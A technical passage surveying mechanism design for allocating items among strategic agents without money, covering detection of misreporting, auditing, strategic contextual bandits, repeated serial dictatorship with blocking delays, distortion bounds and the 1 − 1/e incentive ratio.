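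Yin, Agrawal and Zeevi (2022), in *Online Allocation and Learning in the Presence of Strategic Agents*, study how to allocate T items that arrive one at a time among n agents, each of whom must end up with a fixed share. Before each allocation, every agent reports a value for the current item between 0 and a maximum x̄. (The next section covers agents who report only rankings.) All agents' values are drawn independently from a single distribution, which the planner does not know.

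Suppose two agents must each get half of 1,000 items, and values are uniform between 0 and 1. If both are honest and each item goes to the higher report, each agent gets about 500 items worth 0.67 on average, for a total value of 333. Now suppose agent 1 reports 1 whenever its value is above 0.5 and reports 0 otherwise. The fixed share still limits it to about 500 items, but it gets exactly the ones it values above 0.5, so its total value rises to 375. Agent 2 gets the rest, which are worth 0.5 to it on average, so its total value falls to 250.

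When shares are unequal, the planner gives each agent a head start and allocates each item to the agent with the highest sum of report and head start. The right head starts depend on the distribution of values. If values are uniform between 0 and 1 and agent 1 must get three quarters of the items, it needs a head start of 0.29 over agent 2. If values are uniform between 0 and 0.5, it needs 0.15. Because later head starts depend on earlier reports, an agent can lie either to win the current item or to influence later head starts.

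The mechanism works like this:

1. The planner begins with equal head starts. At rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, it pools all reports so far into one estimated distribution and calculates new head starts from it.
2. In every round, it compares each agent's past reports with everyone else's. For each value x, it calculates what fraction of the agent's reports are at most x, and what fraction of the others' reports are. The test statistic is the largest difference between these two fractions.
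3. If any agent's statistic reaches 32·√(log(256et/δ)/t) in round t, the planner ends the whole allocation, and nobody receives anything more.
4. Once an agent has its full share, the planner allocates the remaining items at random among the agents who do not.

In the example, half of agent 1's reports are 0 and half are 1, so its statistic approaches 0.5.

### Why a single liar gains little

As in the opening section, U is an agent's total utility from honesty and U′ its total from another strategy, here with all the other agents honest. The mechanism is (α, δ)-approximately Bayesian incentive compatible if, for every agent and every such strategy,

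U′ − U ≤ α with probability at least 1 − δ.

Exact BIC rules out any expected gain from misreporting under a known prior. Yin and colleagues prove that their mechanism satisfies the approximate condition with α of order x̄·√(nT·log(nT/δ)), even though the planner has no prior.

The proof first shows that the planner catches large deviations. Let Δ be twice the stopping threshold in round t. Suppose the distribution of the liar's reports, averaged over the rounds so far, differs from the true distribution by at least Δ. With high probability, chance shifts the observed distributions of the liar's reports and the other agents' reports by at most Δ/4 each. The observed difference is then at least Δ/2, which is enough to end the allocation. The standard bound on such errors, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, requires independent samples, but a liar can choose each report based on earlier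 results. Yin and colleagues therefore use a version for adaptive sequences, which has much larger constants.

An agent whose reports stay within Δ of the true distribution gains at most x̄·Δ per round, whatever the current head starts are. For any mix of reports, the agent does best by submitting its highest reports for the items it values most, so shuffling honest-looking reports among items cannot help, even though the test would not detect it. The best mix within the limit moves each report up by Δ in rank. If Δ is 0.1, an item at the 60th percentile of the agent's values gets the report that belongs to the 70th. This raises the agent's chance of winning by at most Δ, and an item is worth at most x̄. With two agents and uniform values, this strategy gains about 0.045 per round until the misreporting agent has its full share. Since Δ shrinks like 1/√t, the total gain is of order √T, ignoring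 logarithms.

The agent could still gain by distorting the head starts. Its reports make up 1/n of the pooled data, so a deviation of Δ moves the pooled distribution by Δ/n. Sampling error adds a term of order 1/√(nt). If the pooled distribution is off by ε, the new head starts change an agent's utility by at most nεx̄ per round, here of order √(n/t). The head starts stay in place for about as many rounds as went into the estimate, so a period that starts in round t adds order √(nt) to the possible gain. Each period is twice as long as the one before, so the last few account for most of the total, which is of order √(nT).

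Yin and colleagues point out that in repeated auctions, a lie that helps an agent now usually hurts it later, and many proofs rely on this conflict. Without money, a lie may help the agent both now and later, so the proof has to limit the immediate and future incentives to lie separately.

If all agents are honest, the mechanism also has low individual regret, which is the difference between what an agent would expect under the best rule for the true distribution and what it actually gets. With probability at least 1 − δ, every agent's regret is at most about

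13.7·x̄·√(nT·log((4n·log₂T + nT)/δ)).

For two agents, a million items and δ = 0.01, this is about 84,000, compared with the 333,000 an agent could expect under the best rule. The planner avoids the T^(2/3) rate of earlier sections because every agent reports a value for every item, even those it does not receive, and there are no prices to learn.

The limit on the gain from lying is far looser. In the same case, the constants in the proof give a limit of more than 5 million, although all the items together are worth at most 1 million. Over a billion items, the limit is about 0.17 per item, half of what an honest agent earns. The test is also lenient. For about the first 21,600 rounds, its threshold is above 1, so no agent can fail it, because two fractions cannot differ by more than 1. It would not catch the liar in the example until about round 92,500. A planner could probably use a much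 lower threshold in practice, but the theorem does not cover one.

### Agents who differ or lie together

Comparing reports works only if honest agents' reports have similar distributions. Suppose agent 1's values are uniform between 0 and 1, and agent 2's are uniform between 0 and 0.8. The distributions of their honest reports differ by 0.2, so the test would end the allocation after about 630,000 items even if both agents were honest. The proof also assumes that agents' values for the same item are independent, which is false if some items are more valuable to everyone.

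The guarantee also does not cover more than one liar. If there are only two agents and both exaggerate in the same way, the test finds no difference. If two of three agents do so, the honest agent's statistic is twice as large as either liar's. An agent who wants to harm the others, and does not mind losing its own items, can submit absurd reports until the planner stops. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that real applications may involve such bad-faith participants.

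*Efficiency, Feasibility, and Incentive-Awareness in Constrained Online Resource Allocation* (Dai, Golrezaei and Jaillet, 2025) allows agents to differ but brings back payments. Its planner also faces long-term limits on resources such as energy or staff time. The usual method gives each scarce resource a shadow price, subtracts the shadow price of the resources an allocation would use from each agent's report, and adjusts the prices after every round. Agents can exploit these adjustments by inflating or withholding demand. The new mechanism keeps the shadow prices fixed for long stretches, charges payments based on VCG, and adds random exploration rounds, so that an agent loses more now by lying than it can gain later. This relies on agents discounting the future.

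In the simpler version, welfare regret is of order T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. With K agents, there is an equilibrium in which they misreport by at most order T^(−1/3) in all but about K·T^(2/3) rounds. A second version predicts how much of each resource nearly honest agents will use under any candidate prices, which reduces regret to order √T. That is the best possible rate even when agents never lie, so Dai and colleagues conclude that handling strategic agents adds almost nothing to the planner's regret. This conclusion depends on the planner being able to charge the agents.

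### Auditing the winner

When agents differ, a planner that knows their value distributions can allocate without money by giving each agent a budget of artificial currency, as some universities do for course places and food banks do for donations. Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet (2025), in *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors*, object that planners usually have to infer these distributions from past reports, which agents may have falsified. In their model, the planner does not know the distributions but can pay for audits.

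In each round, K agents report how much they value a single resource, and one of them gets it. The planner may then audit the winner to learn how much it truly values the resource. The planner cannot take the resource back, but it can exclude a liar from all later rounds. Agents have no fixed shares. Regret is measured against giving the resource to the agent who values it most in every round.

The simplest policy audits each winner with a fixed probability p. Suppose an honest agent can expect to earn V in later rounds. Lying gains it at most 1 now and loses V with probability p, so honesty is better if

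p·V ≥ 1.

An agent with little left to gain may still lie, but it cannot do much damage before an audit removes it. In every equilibrium, regret is at most K(K − 1)/p, and the planner conducts about pT audits. With three agents, a million rounds and p = 0.01, regret is at most 600 and the planner conducts about 10,000 audits.

Such a policy wastes audits early on, when agents have the most to lose. An agent who expects to earn 0.3 per round with 10,000 rounds left has 3,000 at stake, so an audit probability of 1 in 3,000 is enough to deter it from lying. With 100 rounds left, the probability has to be 1 in 30. Dai and colleagues' AdaAudit mechanism makes the probability inversely proportional to the agent's expected future earnings. The number of audits then grows like log T, because the sum of 1/(T − t) over all rounds does. Near the end, even a guaranteed audit no longer deters lying, but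 each agent can be caught only once.

To set these probabilities, AdaAudit has to estimate how often each agent would win if everyone were honest, and agents can distort that estimate too. The planner therefore audits every win while it collects data, then announces the estimate and lets any agent object. If the estimate for one agent is too high, the planner will audit that agent too rarely, and that agent's rivals have reason to object. If the estimate is too low, the planner will audit the agent too often, and the agent is supposed to object. Its motive to do so looks weak, since an audit does not harm an honest winner in this model.

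If at least one agent always values the resource at c or more, AdaAudit has an equilibrium with regret of at most K² and order K³·log T/c audits. With three agents who win equally often, c = 0.2 and a million rounds, regret is at most 9. If the estimates are accurate, the planner conducts about 5,000 audits, plus those needed for estimation. Auditing with a fixed probability would take about 667,000 audits to guarantee the same regret. However, that guarantee holds in every equilibrium, while AdaAudit's holds in one that Dai and colleagues construct. Agents must know one another's distributions to play that equilibrium.

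The same bounds hold if winners can shift an audit's result by a limited amount. Roughly, every agent then exaggerates by that amount, which leaves the order of the reports unchanged. Dai and colleagues also prove that regret of order K is unavoidable in some cases. They show that a planner limited to a constant number of audits can face regret of at least order √(T/log T) if that constant is too small. Both results hold even if the planner knows the distributions.

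### Sellers who exaggerate their features

On a shopping platform, the planner can check a seller's claims against what customers experience. *Strategic Linear Contextual Bandits* (Kleine Buening, Saha and colleagues, 2024) treats each of K arms as an agent that wants to be chosen as often as possible. In every round, each arm reports d features, such as how well its product suits the current customer. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the true features, and the planner observes a noisy reward only for the arm it chooses.

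Standard algorithms fail when arms can misreport their features. Under LinUCB, the usual UCB rule for linear contextual bandits, every arm's best strategy is to report whatever features currently look best. All arms then look equally good, so the planner in effect chooses at random, and regret is generally proportional to the number of rounds, T.

Kleine Buening and colleagues borrow the grim trigger from the theory of repeated games, where one player's defection ends cooperation for good. If the planner knows the weights, it can translate each report into a promised reward. It chooses the arm with the highest promise and permanently removes an arm once

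total promised reward > total observed reward + 2·√(n·log T),

where n is the number of times it has chosen that arm. Over 10,000 rounds, an arm that always exaggerates by 0.5 lasts for about 150 selections, and one that exaggerates by 0.1 lasts for about 3,700.

To take a round from a better, honest arm, a lying arm has to exaggerate its reward by at least the difference between their true rewards. If these differences never fall below some constant, the lying arm can take only order √T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, before the planner removes it. Honesty is therefore an approximate equilibrium, in which an arm may gain at most order √T selections by lying. When all arms are honest, regret is at most 1/T. In every exact equilibrium, regret is at most of order K²·√(KT). This bound is larger partly because the planner may have removed arms that it later needs.

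The proof assumes that arms never understate their value. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example that shows why this assumption matters. One arm is worth 0 and 1 in alternate rounds, and the other is always worth 1/4. If the first arm always claims 1/2, its claims match its average reward, so the planner chooses it every round, although it is the better arm in only half of them. When rewards are either 0 or 1, the planner cannot distinguish this arm from an honest one worth 1/2.

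If the weights are unknown, arms can also distort the planner's estimates of them. The Optimistic Grim Trigger Mechanism (OptGTM) keeps separate estimates for each arm, based only on that arm's reports and rewards, instead of trying to find the true weights. It removes an arm if even a cautious prediction from its reports exceeds an optimistic estimate of what it delivered. The planner must use the predictions it made at the time, because later estimates adapt to the arm's rewards and would hide the discrepancy. The possible gain from lying and the regret under honesty are then both of order d·√(KT), up to logarithms.

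Exact truthfulness is possible if rewards contain no noise and the planner knows the weights. The planner removes an arm the first time its reward doesn't match its report, and chooses at random among the remaining arms in the last K + 1 rounds. An arm that lies gains at most one selection and loses its chance at those final rounds, in which an honest arm can expect slightly more than one. Kleine Buening and colleagues conjecture that noise makes exact truthfulness incompatible with low regret, because the planner can't tell a single lie from an unlucky reward.

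They also simulated five arms that adjusted their features over 20 periods of 10,000 rounds each. LinUCB did better than OptGTM at first, when the arms were honest, but by the end it was almost as bad as random choice. OptGTM's regret stayed about the same throughout. The arms still altered their features under OptGTM, but this had little effect on which arms it chose.

### Judging an agent by the others' data

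OptGTM learns about each arm separately, which wastes information if all arms share the same weights. *COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the other agents' data to predict what an agent should deliver, so the agent cannot influence its own benchmark. The planner removes the agent if a cautious version of this prediction, summed over its selections, exceeds an optimistic estimate of its actual rewards. Before each choice, the planner also skips any agent whose own data make it look better than the others' data do, unless this would exclude every agent. With honest agents, regret is of order d·√T up to logarithms, a factor of √K better than OptGTM's bound.

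The weakness is that the other agents may not have supplied enough data. Suppose there is one feature with a true weight of 1. Agent 1's feature value is 1/2 and it reports this truthfully, while agent 2's is 1/4 but it reports 1. The planner chooses agent 2, observes rewards of about 1/4 and concludes that the weight is 1/4. It then expects only 1/8 from agent 1 and never chooses it, so it has no independent data to detect agent 2's misreport. In every round it earns 1/4 less than it would from agent 1. OptGTM would avoid this because agent 2's misreport could not affect its estimate for agent 1.

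Verma and colleagues present this example themselves, and their regret bound accounts for the problem. If agents exaggerate, the bound for N agents is of order C·d·√T + √(NT), where C measures how much wider the planner's confidence intervals become without one agent's data. In the example, C grows like √T, so the bound becomes linear in T and is useless. The bound also holds only if the planner's optimistic estimates remain high enough despite the false data, and this condition fails in the example too. The limit on a liar's gain does not cover lies that cause the planner to remove an honest agent. Such lies are possible because each agent's reports are used to test the others. Colluding agents can corrupt the benchmark in the same way.

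In the main experiments, five agents with ten-dimensional features competed over 1,000 rounds, and one agent exaggerated. COBRA had lower regret than OptGTM, LinUCB and Thompson sampling for both linear and squared rewards. When all agents were honest, it matched LinUCB and Thompson sampling and did better than OptGTM. A variant based on Thompson sampling did best against liars, although the theorems cover only the UCB version. The simulations drew all agents' true features from the same distribution, so the honest agents' data covered the liar's features well. These conditions suit COBRA best.

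## Ranked reports and services that can be blocked

OptGTM and COBRA check an agent's reports against the rewards the planner later observes. A planner that receives only rankings cannot do this. In the sequential blocked matching model of Bishop and colleagues, the planner also cannot charge agents, so it has to choose an allocation rule under which they gain little by lying.

The model has n agents and s services, where s is at least n. In each of T rounds, the planner gives each agent at most one service and never gives two agents the same one. An agent earns a reward each time it gets a service, and the service is then unavailable to everyone until its blocking delay has passed. With a delay of 3, a service assigned in round 1 is free again in round 4. Everyone knows the delays, which can differ between agents as well as services. For example, employers may hire the same freelancer for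 contracts of different lengths. The agent does not have to wait, so an employer can hire a second freelancer while the first is still at work.

Agents here already know their preferences (a later section covers agents who must first learn them). Each agent submits one ranking before the first round, and the planner then fixes the whole schedule. A policy is truthful if ranking honestly is each agent's best choice when the others are honest, whatever the rewards and delays.

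### One round without blocking

With only one round, delays do not matter, and the planner can use random serial dictatorship. This mechanism puts the agents in random order and gives each in turn its highest-ranked remaining service. Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang call this mechanism random priority in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings* (2014).

When its turn comes, an agent gets the remaining service it ranked highest, so ranking honestly gets it the best one available. Its ranking doesn't affect its place in the order or which services remain. Honesty is therefore optimal for every order, even one known in advance, and whatever the others report, so the mechanism is dominant-strategy truthful.

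### Why repetition creates a motive to lie

If no service had a delay longer than one round, the planner could run random serial dictatorship afresh in every round and the mechanism would remain truthful. With longer delays, an agent may want to take a popular service early and leave its favourite for later.

Suppose there are two agents, three services and two rounds, and a service assigned in the first round is unavailable in the second. Agent 1 values a at 0.5, b at 0.4 and c at 0.1. Agent 2 values b at 0.8, c at 0.2 and a at 0. The planner draws agent 1 first and keeps this order in both rounds. If agent 1 reports honestly, it gets a in the first round and agent 2 gets b. Only c is left for the second round, so agent 1 earns a total of 0.6. If agent 1 instead ranks b first, it gets b and agent 2 gets c. Agent 1 then gets a in the second round, for a total of 0.9. If the planner had drawn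 agent 2 first, agent 2 would have taken b anyway and the lie would have made no difference.

The planner can restore truthfulness by running random serial dictatorship only when every service is free. If the longest delay is D̃ rounds, it does this once every D̃ rounds and assigns nothing in between. No assignment then affects a later one, but most rounds may go unused. If one service has a delay of 30 rounds, a service that is free again after one round is still idle for 29 rounds out of 30.

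An agent's ranking effectively selects one schedule from those the mechanism offers. Offering more schedules lets the planner use services more fully, but makes it harder to ensure that an honest ranking always selects the best one. Finding the best schedule is computationally hard even for a single agent.

### Repeated random serial dictatorship

Bishop and colleagues accept a limited motive to lie in return for fuller use of the services. Their mechanism, repeated random serial dictatorship (RRSD), gives each agent in turn a schedule for the entire horizon:

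1. Every agent submits a ranking.
2. The planner draws an order of the agents at random.
3. For the first agent, it takes the top-ranked service and assigns it in the earliest feasible round, then in the next feasible round, and so on until round T. It then does the same with the agent's second-ranked service, and continues down the ranking.
4. It repeats step 3 for each later agent, without changing any assignment it has already made.

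A round is feasible if the agent has no other service in that round, the service is free, and the new assignment would end before the next one already scheduled for that service.

Suppose the first agent in the order has these rewards and delays:

| Service | Reward per assignment | Delay in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 3 |
| b | 0.45 | 2 |
| c | 0.05 | 3 |

With the honest ranking, the planner first places a in rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, then places b in round 2. Service b is free again in round 4, but the agent already has a in that round, so b waits until round 5. Service c fills the remaining rounds. If the agent ranks b first and a second, b takes every odd round. Service a goes into round 2 and is free again in round 5, but b occupies that round, so a waits until round 6.

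| Ranking | Rounds 1 to 8 | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (honest) | a b c a b c a b | 0.333 |
| b, a, c | b a b c b a b c | 0.3625 |

The averages are for the long run. Over 12 rounds, the agent earns 4.00 by being honest and 4.35 by lying, a gain of about 9 percent. When it lies, it loses one of its four turns with a and one with c, but gets two more with b. No feasible schedule would earn this agent more in the long run, so it cannot find a better lie. The next section derives the general limit on the gain from such a lie.

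The lie works because an honest ranking orders services by reward per assignment and ignores how long each one is unavailable. Reward divided by delay is 0.225 per round for b but only 0.167 for a. The planner cannot correct for this because it knows the delays but not the rewards.

An agent must submit its ranking before it learns its place in the order. If it is the only agent, it is always first and always benefits from the lie. With other agents, the lie has to benefit it on average over all the places it might get. Agents later in the order may find few services free. For example, if the first agent is honest, a and c are in constant use from round 3 on, and b is free only in rounds 4, 7, 10 and so on. A second agent could use b in those rounds only if its own delay for b was a single round.

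### What a planner loses by seeing only rankings

Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best possible total reward to the expected total reward the policy earns from honest rankings. Bishop and colleagues note that this measure is useful only if the policy gives agents good reason to be honest.

The bounds assume that each agent's values for all services add up to 1. *The Distortion of Stable Matching* (2026) calls this unit-sum assumption the standard normalization for mechanisms that use only rankings. Without it, one agent might value a service a million times as much as another agent with the same ranking, and the distortion of any deterministic rule is unbounded (Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues, *A Few Queries Go a Long Way*, 2020).

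The assumption also changes which assignment is best. Suppose one team earns 10 on machine A and 5 on machine B, and another earns 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B. To maximize total earnings, the planner should give A to the first team, for a total of 10.1 instead of 5.9. If each team's values are first scaled to add up to 1, the planner should give A to the second team, for a scaled total of 1.23 instead of 0.77. We can therefore infer little about total earnings from a bound on distortion when some agents have much more at stake than others.

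For a single round with n agents and n services, Amanatidis and colleagues show that the best deterministic rule has distortion of order n². The planner can achieve this rate just by giving one agent its favourite service. That service is worth at least 1/n to the agent, and no assignment is worth more than n in total, so the distortion is at most n².

A worst-case example shows that no deterministic rule has a better rate. Every agent ranks the same service a first. The agents form pairs, and both members of a pair rank the same service second. After the rule produces an assignment, values are chosen that fit the rankings and make the assignment as bad as possible. The agent that got a values all services equally, at 1/n each. Any agent that got its second choice values only a. Every other agent got neither a nor its second choice, and values those two services at 1/2 each. The assignment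 is then worth 1/n, whereas giving each pair's second choice to a member who did not get it yields about n/4. With 100 agents, the totals are 0.01 and about 25.

Randomization reduces the loss to order √n. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove that random serial dictatorship achieves this rate and that no rule based on rankings can do better. Truthful rules that ask for numerical values cannot improve on it either.

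Their lower bound uses groups of agents with identical rankings. With 100 agents, there are ten groups of ten, each with a different favourite service. In each group, one agent values the favourite at almost 1, while the other nine value each of the ten favourites at about 0.1. The best assignment gives each favourite to the agent who values it at almost 1, for a total of about 10. The planner cannot identify these agents from the rankings, so in the worst case each has at most a one-in-ten chance of getting its favourite, even if the rule treats members of a group differently. The expected value of each favourite is then at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.19, and the total is at most about 1.9.

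Two observations explain why random serial dictatorship loses no more than order √n. An agent in position l of the order can lose at most l − 1 services to earlier agents, so it gets its l-th favourite or better. Since each position has probability 1/n, the agent's expected value is at least 1/n of the sum of its values, and the expected total across all n agents is at least 1. This proves the bound when the best possible total is of order √n or less.

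If the best total is larger, many agents must each have a service they value highly and could all get at once. Suppose k agents do, each with a value near 1. Every pick removes at most two of them from contention: the agent who picks and the agent whose service is taken. On average, at least about k²/(4n) of them still get a service they value highly. With 100 agents, this guarantees a total of about 1 out of a possible 20 when k = 20, and about 6 out of a possible 50 when k = 50. The ratio is worst when k is of order √n. According to *Social Welfare in One-Sided Matching Mechanisms* (2015), the guarantee holds in every equilibrium of the mechanism, including those in which agents do not rank honestly.

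These are worst cases over all possible values. If values are random draws from suitable distributions, *The Distortion of Prior-Independent b-Matching Mechanisms* (2026) gives a ranking-based mechanism with distortion of e/(e − 1), about 1.58, for any number of agents. No ranking-based mechanism can guarantee lower distortion, even if it knows the distribution.

The planner can also ask agents for a few numerical values. In a deterministic algorithm by Amanatidis and colleagues, the planner asks each agent for the value of its favourite service, then uses binary search to find where the agent's values fall below certain fractions of that amount. Asking each agent on the order of log n questions reduces distortion to order √n, and asking on the order of (log n)² makes it constant, even without the unit-sum assumption. However, the algorithm relies on roughly accurate answers, and an agent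 might exaggerate to get a better service.

Agents can more easily answer whether a value exceeds a threshold. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Matching* (2024) proves that with t thresholds, any randomized mechanism has distortion of at least order n^(1/(t+1)). With one threshold, this bound is of order √n, which random serial dictatorship achieves from rankings alone.

### Distortion when services are blocked

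For the model with blocking, Bishop and colleagues state that the best possible distortion with s services is of order s for deterministic policies and √s for randomized ones. They report that RRSD achieves the randomized rate and that a derandomized version achieves the deterministic rate. With 100 services, ignoring constants, the distortion is 100 for deterministic policies and 10 for randomized ones.

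The lower bound for randomized policies follows from the same groups of agents. If every delay is D rounds, the planner can assign each service only once every D rounds. This divides both the best total and the policy's total by D, so the ratio stays the same.

The proof of the upper bound spreads each reward evenly over its delay, so a service worth 0.45 with a delay of 2 counts as 0.225 a round. The best schedule can then be compared with a one-round assignment, for which random serial dictatorship has distortion of order √s. But in a single round each agent takes only one service, whereas under RRSD the first agent takes one in every round and can occupy all the services if delays are long.

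Suppose there are 100 agents, 100 services and 10,000 rounds, and every delay is 100 rounds. Each agent has a different favourite, which it values at 0.901, and values every other service at 0.001. The best schedule gives every agent its favourite once every 100 rounds, for a total value of 9,010. Under RRSD, the first agent gets its favourite in round 1 and a different service in each of the next 99 rounds, and this cycle repeats. Its total value is 1 per cycle, or 100 over all rounds, and nobody else gets anything. The best schedule is worth 90 times as much, and this ratio grows in proportion to the number of services, s, if the number of agents and the delay grow with it. The seemingly wasteful alternative of running random serial dictatorship only when all services are free would achieve the full 9,010 and be truthful.

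More generally, suppose there are as many agents as services and every delay is D rounds, with D at most s. Agents then take D services each, in order, until none are left, and the same kind of example gives a ratio of about D. RRSD can therefore have distortion of order √s only if delays are not much longer than √s rounds.

A weaker bound holds for all delays when the horizon is long. Each agent has a 1/n chance of being first in the order. An agent that is first earns at least a fixed share of the most it could earn with all the services to itself, as the next section shows. No agent earns more than that maximum in the best schedule, so RRSD's distortion is at most of order n, and n is no larger than s.

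A deterministic planner can get the same guarantee with the derandomized version of RRSD, which divides the horizon into blocks and uses a different order of agents in each. It skips any assignment that would run past the end of a block, so every block starts with all services free. With n blocks, rotating the order puts each agent first in one of them. The blocks must be long compared with the delays, or the skipped assignments will waste much of the time.

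The lower bound of order s for deterministic policies depends on how long the delays are relative to the horizon. If each delay lasts for the whole horizon, the planner can assign each service only once and cannot alternate it among agents, so the paired-agent argument from the one-round proof still applies. The agent that gets service a may also get other services, but its values add up to 1, so it earns at most 1. Everyone else earns nothing, while the best schedule is worth about n/4. With as many services as agents, the ratio is therefore at least about s/4.

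If the horizon is long enough, a deterministic planner can instead go through all n! orders, one per block. Each agent then gets each service almost exactly as often as it would on average under RRSD, so the distortion is almost the same. Randomization therefore has no lasting advantage when agents' values stay the same, although going through every order takes 3.6 million blocks with ten agents. In the opening example with two teams, alternating between the two assignments earns exactly as much on average as tossing a coin.

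## The 1 − 1/e bound on the gain from lying

In the previous section, an agent that swapped two services in its ranking earned about 9 percent more under RRSD. Bishop and colleagues bound the gain from any such lie using the incentive ratio, which comes from work by Chen, Deng, Zhang and Zhang on Fisher markets. In these markets, buyers with fixed budgets compete for goods, and prices adjust until supply equals demand. A buyer can shift prices in its favour by misstating its tastes.

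For a ranking mechanism, the ratio is an agent's expected reward from ranking honestly divided by its expected reward from its best ranking, in the worst case over all rewards, delays and honest rankings by the other agents. Bishop and colleagues state that RRSD's ratio is at least 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632, as the horizon T grows. An agent could then earn at most about 58 percent more by lying than by telling the truth, since 1/0.632 is about 1.58. This gain per round need not shrink as T grows, unlike the gain under an asymptotically truthful mechanism.

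For comparison, *The Incentive Ratio in Exchange Economies* shows that lying in a Fisher market can at most double a buyer's utility if the values of the goods add up, or if the buyer needs the goods in fixed proportions. If the buyer spends a fixed share of its budget on each good, lying can raise its utility by at most 44 percent. Under the probabilistic serial rule, in which agents claim shares of their favourite remaining items at equal speed, lying can raise an agent's utility by at most 50 percent, according to *Bounded Incentives in Manipulating the Probabilistic Serial Rule* (2020).

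### The bound for a single agent

Suppose an agent has all the services to itself, numbered from best to worst, with rewards μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … ≥ μ_s and delays D₁, D₂, …, D_s. If the agent ranks them honestly, RRSD places service 1 as often as possible, then fits service 2 into the remaining rounds, and so on.

Consider the rounds that the better services leave free when RRSD reaches service j. It puts service j in the first of them. The service is then unavailable for D_j − 1 rounds, so RRSD skips at most D_j − 1 free rounds before it can use the service again. Service j therefore fills at least a fraction 1/D_j of the free rounds and leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/D_j of them empty. Together, the top k services fill at least

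1 − (1 − 1/D₁)(1 − 1/D₂)…(1 − 1/D_k)

of all rounds.

Let S_k be the sum 1/D₁ + … + 1/D_k. Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), the top k services fill at least 1 − e^(−S_k) of the rounds. The curve 1 − e^(−x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 − 1/e at x = 1 and bends downwards, so between these points it lies above the straight line that joins them. The filled share is therefore at least

(1 − 1/e)·min(1, S_k).

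No schedule can give the top k services much more than a fraction min(1, S_k) of the rounds, because it can use service j only once every D_j rounds and cannot fill more rounds than there are. A few extra uses may fit in at the end of the horizon, so the bound is asymptotic. For every k, the honest schedule thus gives the top k services at least 63 percent of the rounds that any schedule could give them.

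The same percentage applies to rewards. If N_k is the number of rounds that the top k services fill, the agent's total reward is

(μ₁ − μ₂)·N₁ + (μ₂ − μ₃)·N₂ + … + μ_s·N_s.

Each of these terms is at least 63 percent of its highest possible value, so the total is too.

In the previous section's example with services a, b and c, the argument implies that an honest agent earns at least 0.322 per round and that no schedule can yield more than 0.40. Honesty actually yields 0.333 and the best lie 0.3625, a ratio of 0.92.

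### Blocking bandits

Bishop and colleagues take the single-agent bound from *Blocking Bandits* (Basu, Sen and colleagues, 2019). In that model, a planner uses one arm per round, which is then unavailable for a fixed time. For example, a website might not want to recommend the same book twice in a week. Basu and colleagues prove that a greedy planner, who always uses the best available arm, earns at least 1 − 1/e of the optimum in the long run. Their proof compares the greedy planner with a linear program that allows fractional uses of an arm. If the first agent ranks the arms honestly, RRSD gives that agent exactly this greedy schedule.

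They also show that greedy can lose a quarter of the optimum. One version of their example has two services each worth 0.34 with a delay of 4, and one worth 0.32 with a delay of 2. An honest agent gets the two better services in rounds 1 and 2, the third in round 3, and nothing in round 4, so it earns 1.00 every four rounds. If it ranks the short-delay service first, it gets that service in every odd round and the other two in the even rounds, and earns 1.32.

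Larger examples of this kind bring the loss closer to the limit. Suppose an agent has nine services with a delay of 27, three with a delay of 9 and one with a delay of 3. All are worth nearly the same, but services with longer delays are worth slightly more. If the agent ranks them honestly, the nine best services fill the first 9 of every 27 rounds, the next three fill 6 of the remaining 18, and the last one fills 4 of the remaining 12, for a total of 19. If the agent instead ranks them from shortest to longest delay, they fill all 27 rounds, and the agent earns 42 percent more.

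With k levels instead of three, where level i has k^(i−1) services with a delay of k^i, the ratio is 1 − (1 − 1/k)^k, which tends to 1 − 1/e as k grows. Bishop and colleagues left open whether RRSD's ratio is better than 1 − 1/e, and these examples show that it is not. But getting close to this bound takes many services. Four levels need 85 services and allow a gain of 46 percent, while ten levels need more than a billion and allow 54 percent.

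Basu and colleagues also study a planner who does not know the rewards. Their UCB Greedy rule uses the available arm with the highest upper confidence bound, and its regret relative to greedy with known rewards grows like log T. Some of the planner's exploration adds no regret, because it has to use other arms while the best ones are unavailable.

In some simulations, the learning rule earned more than greedy with known rewards, and the gap was proportional to T. This can happen with two arms worth 1 with a delay of 4 and one arm worth 1/2 with a delay of 2. Greedy uses all three in a row, waits a round, and earns 2.5 every four rounds. If an estimation error makes the planner start with the arm worth 1/2, it can enter a cycle that alternates this arm with the other two and earns 3 every four rounds.

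### Agents later in the order

The derivation applies to the first agent in RRSD's random order because every service is still fully available to it. Later agents have to fit around the schedules of earlier ones, and for them the bound can fail with as few as four agents in total. Bishop and colleagues claim that the bound holds for later agents too, but the proof contains an error.

Suppose a rival is ahead of the agent in the order. The rival likes service C best, with a delay of 2, and B second, with a delay of 1. It gets C in odd rounds and B in even rounds. The agent values A at 0.501, with a delay of 2, B at 0.499, with a delay of 1, and all other services at 0.

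| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | C | B | C | B |
| Agent, honest (A, then B) | A | – | A | – |
| Agent, lying (B, then A) | B | A | B | A |

If the agent is honest, A takes up the odd rounds, the only rounds in which B is free. Lying lets the agent use both services and almost doubles its reward.

When the agent comes before the rival, honesty and the lie earn almost the same. The expected ratio with one rival is therefore about 3/4. Now suppose there are three rivals. Each has its own favourite with a delay of 2, then ranks B second and a fallback service of its own third. Whichever rival comes first takes B in the even rounds, and the others use their fallbacks. The agent has a 1/4 chance of being first. Otherwise, honesty earns about half as much as the lie, so the ratio is about

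1/4 + (3/4)·(1/2) = 0.625,

which is just below 1 − 1/e. With more rivals, it approaches 1/2.

The proof counts how many uses of a service the agent loses to earlier agents and treats this loss as a longer delay. In the example, the proof treats B as having a delay of 2, so by the single-agent formula the honest agent would get B in a quarter of all rounds. The honest agent actually never gets B, because the rival uses it in exactly the rounds that A leaves free. The figure of a quarter would be correct if the rival used B equally often in odd and even rounds.

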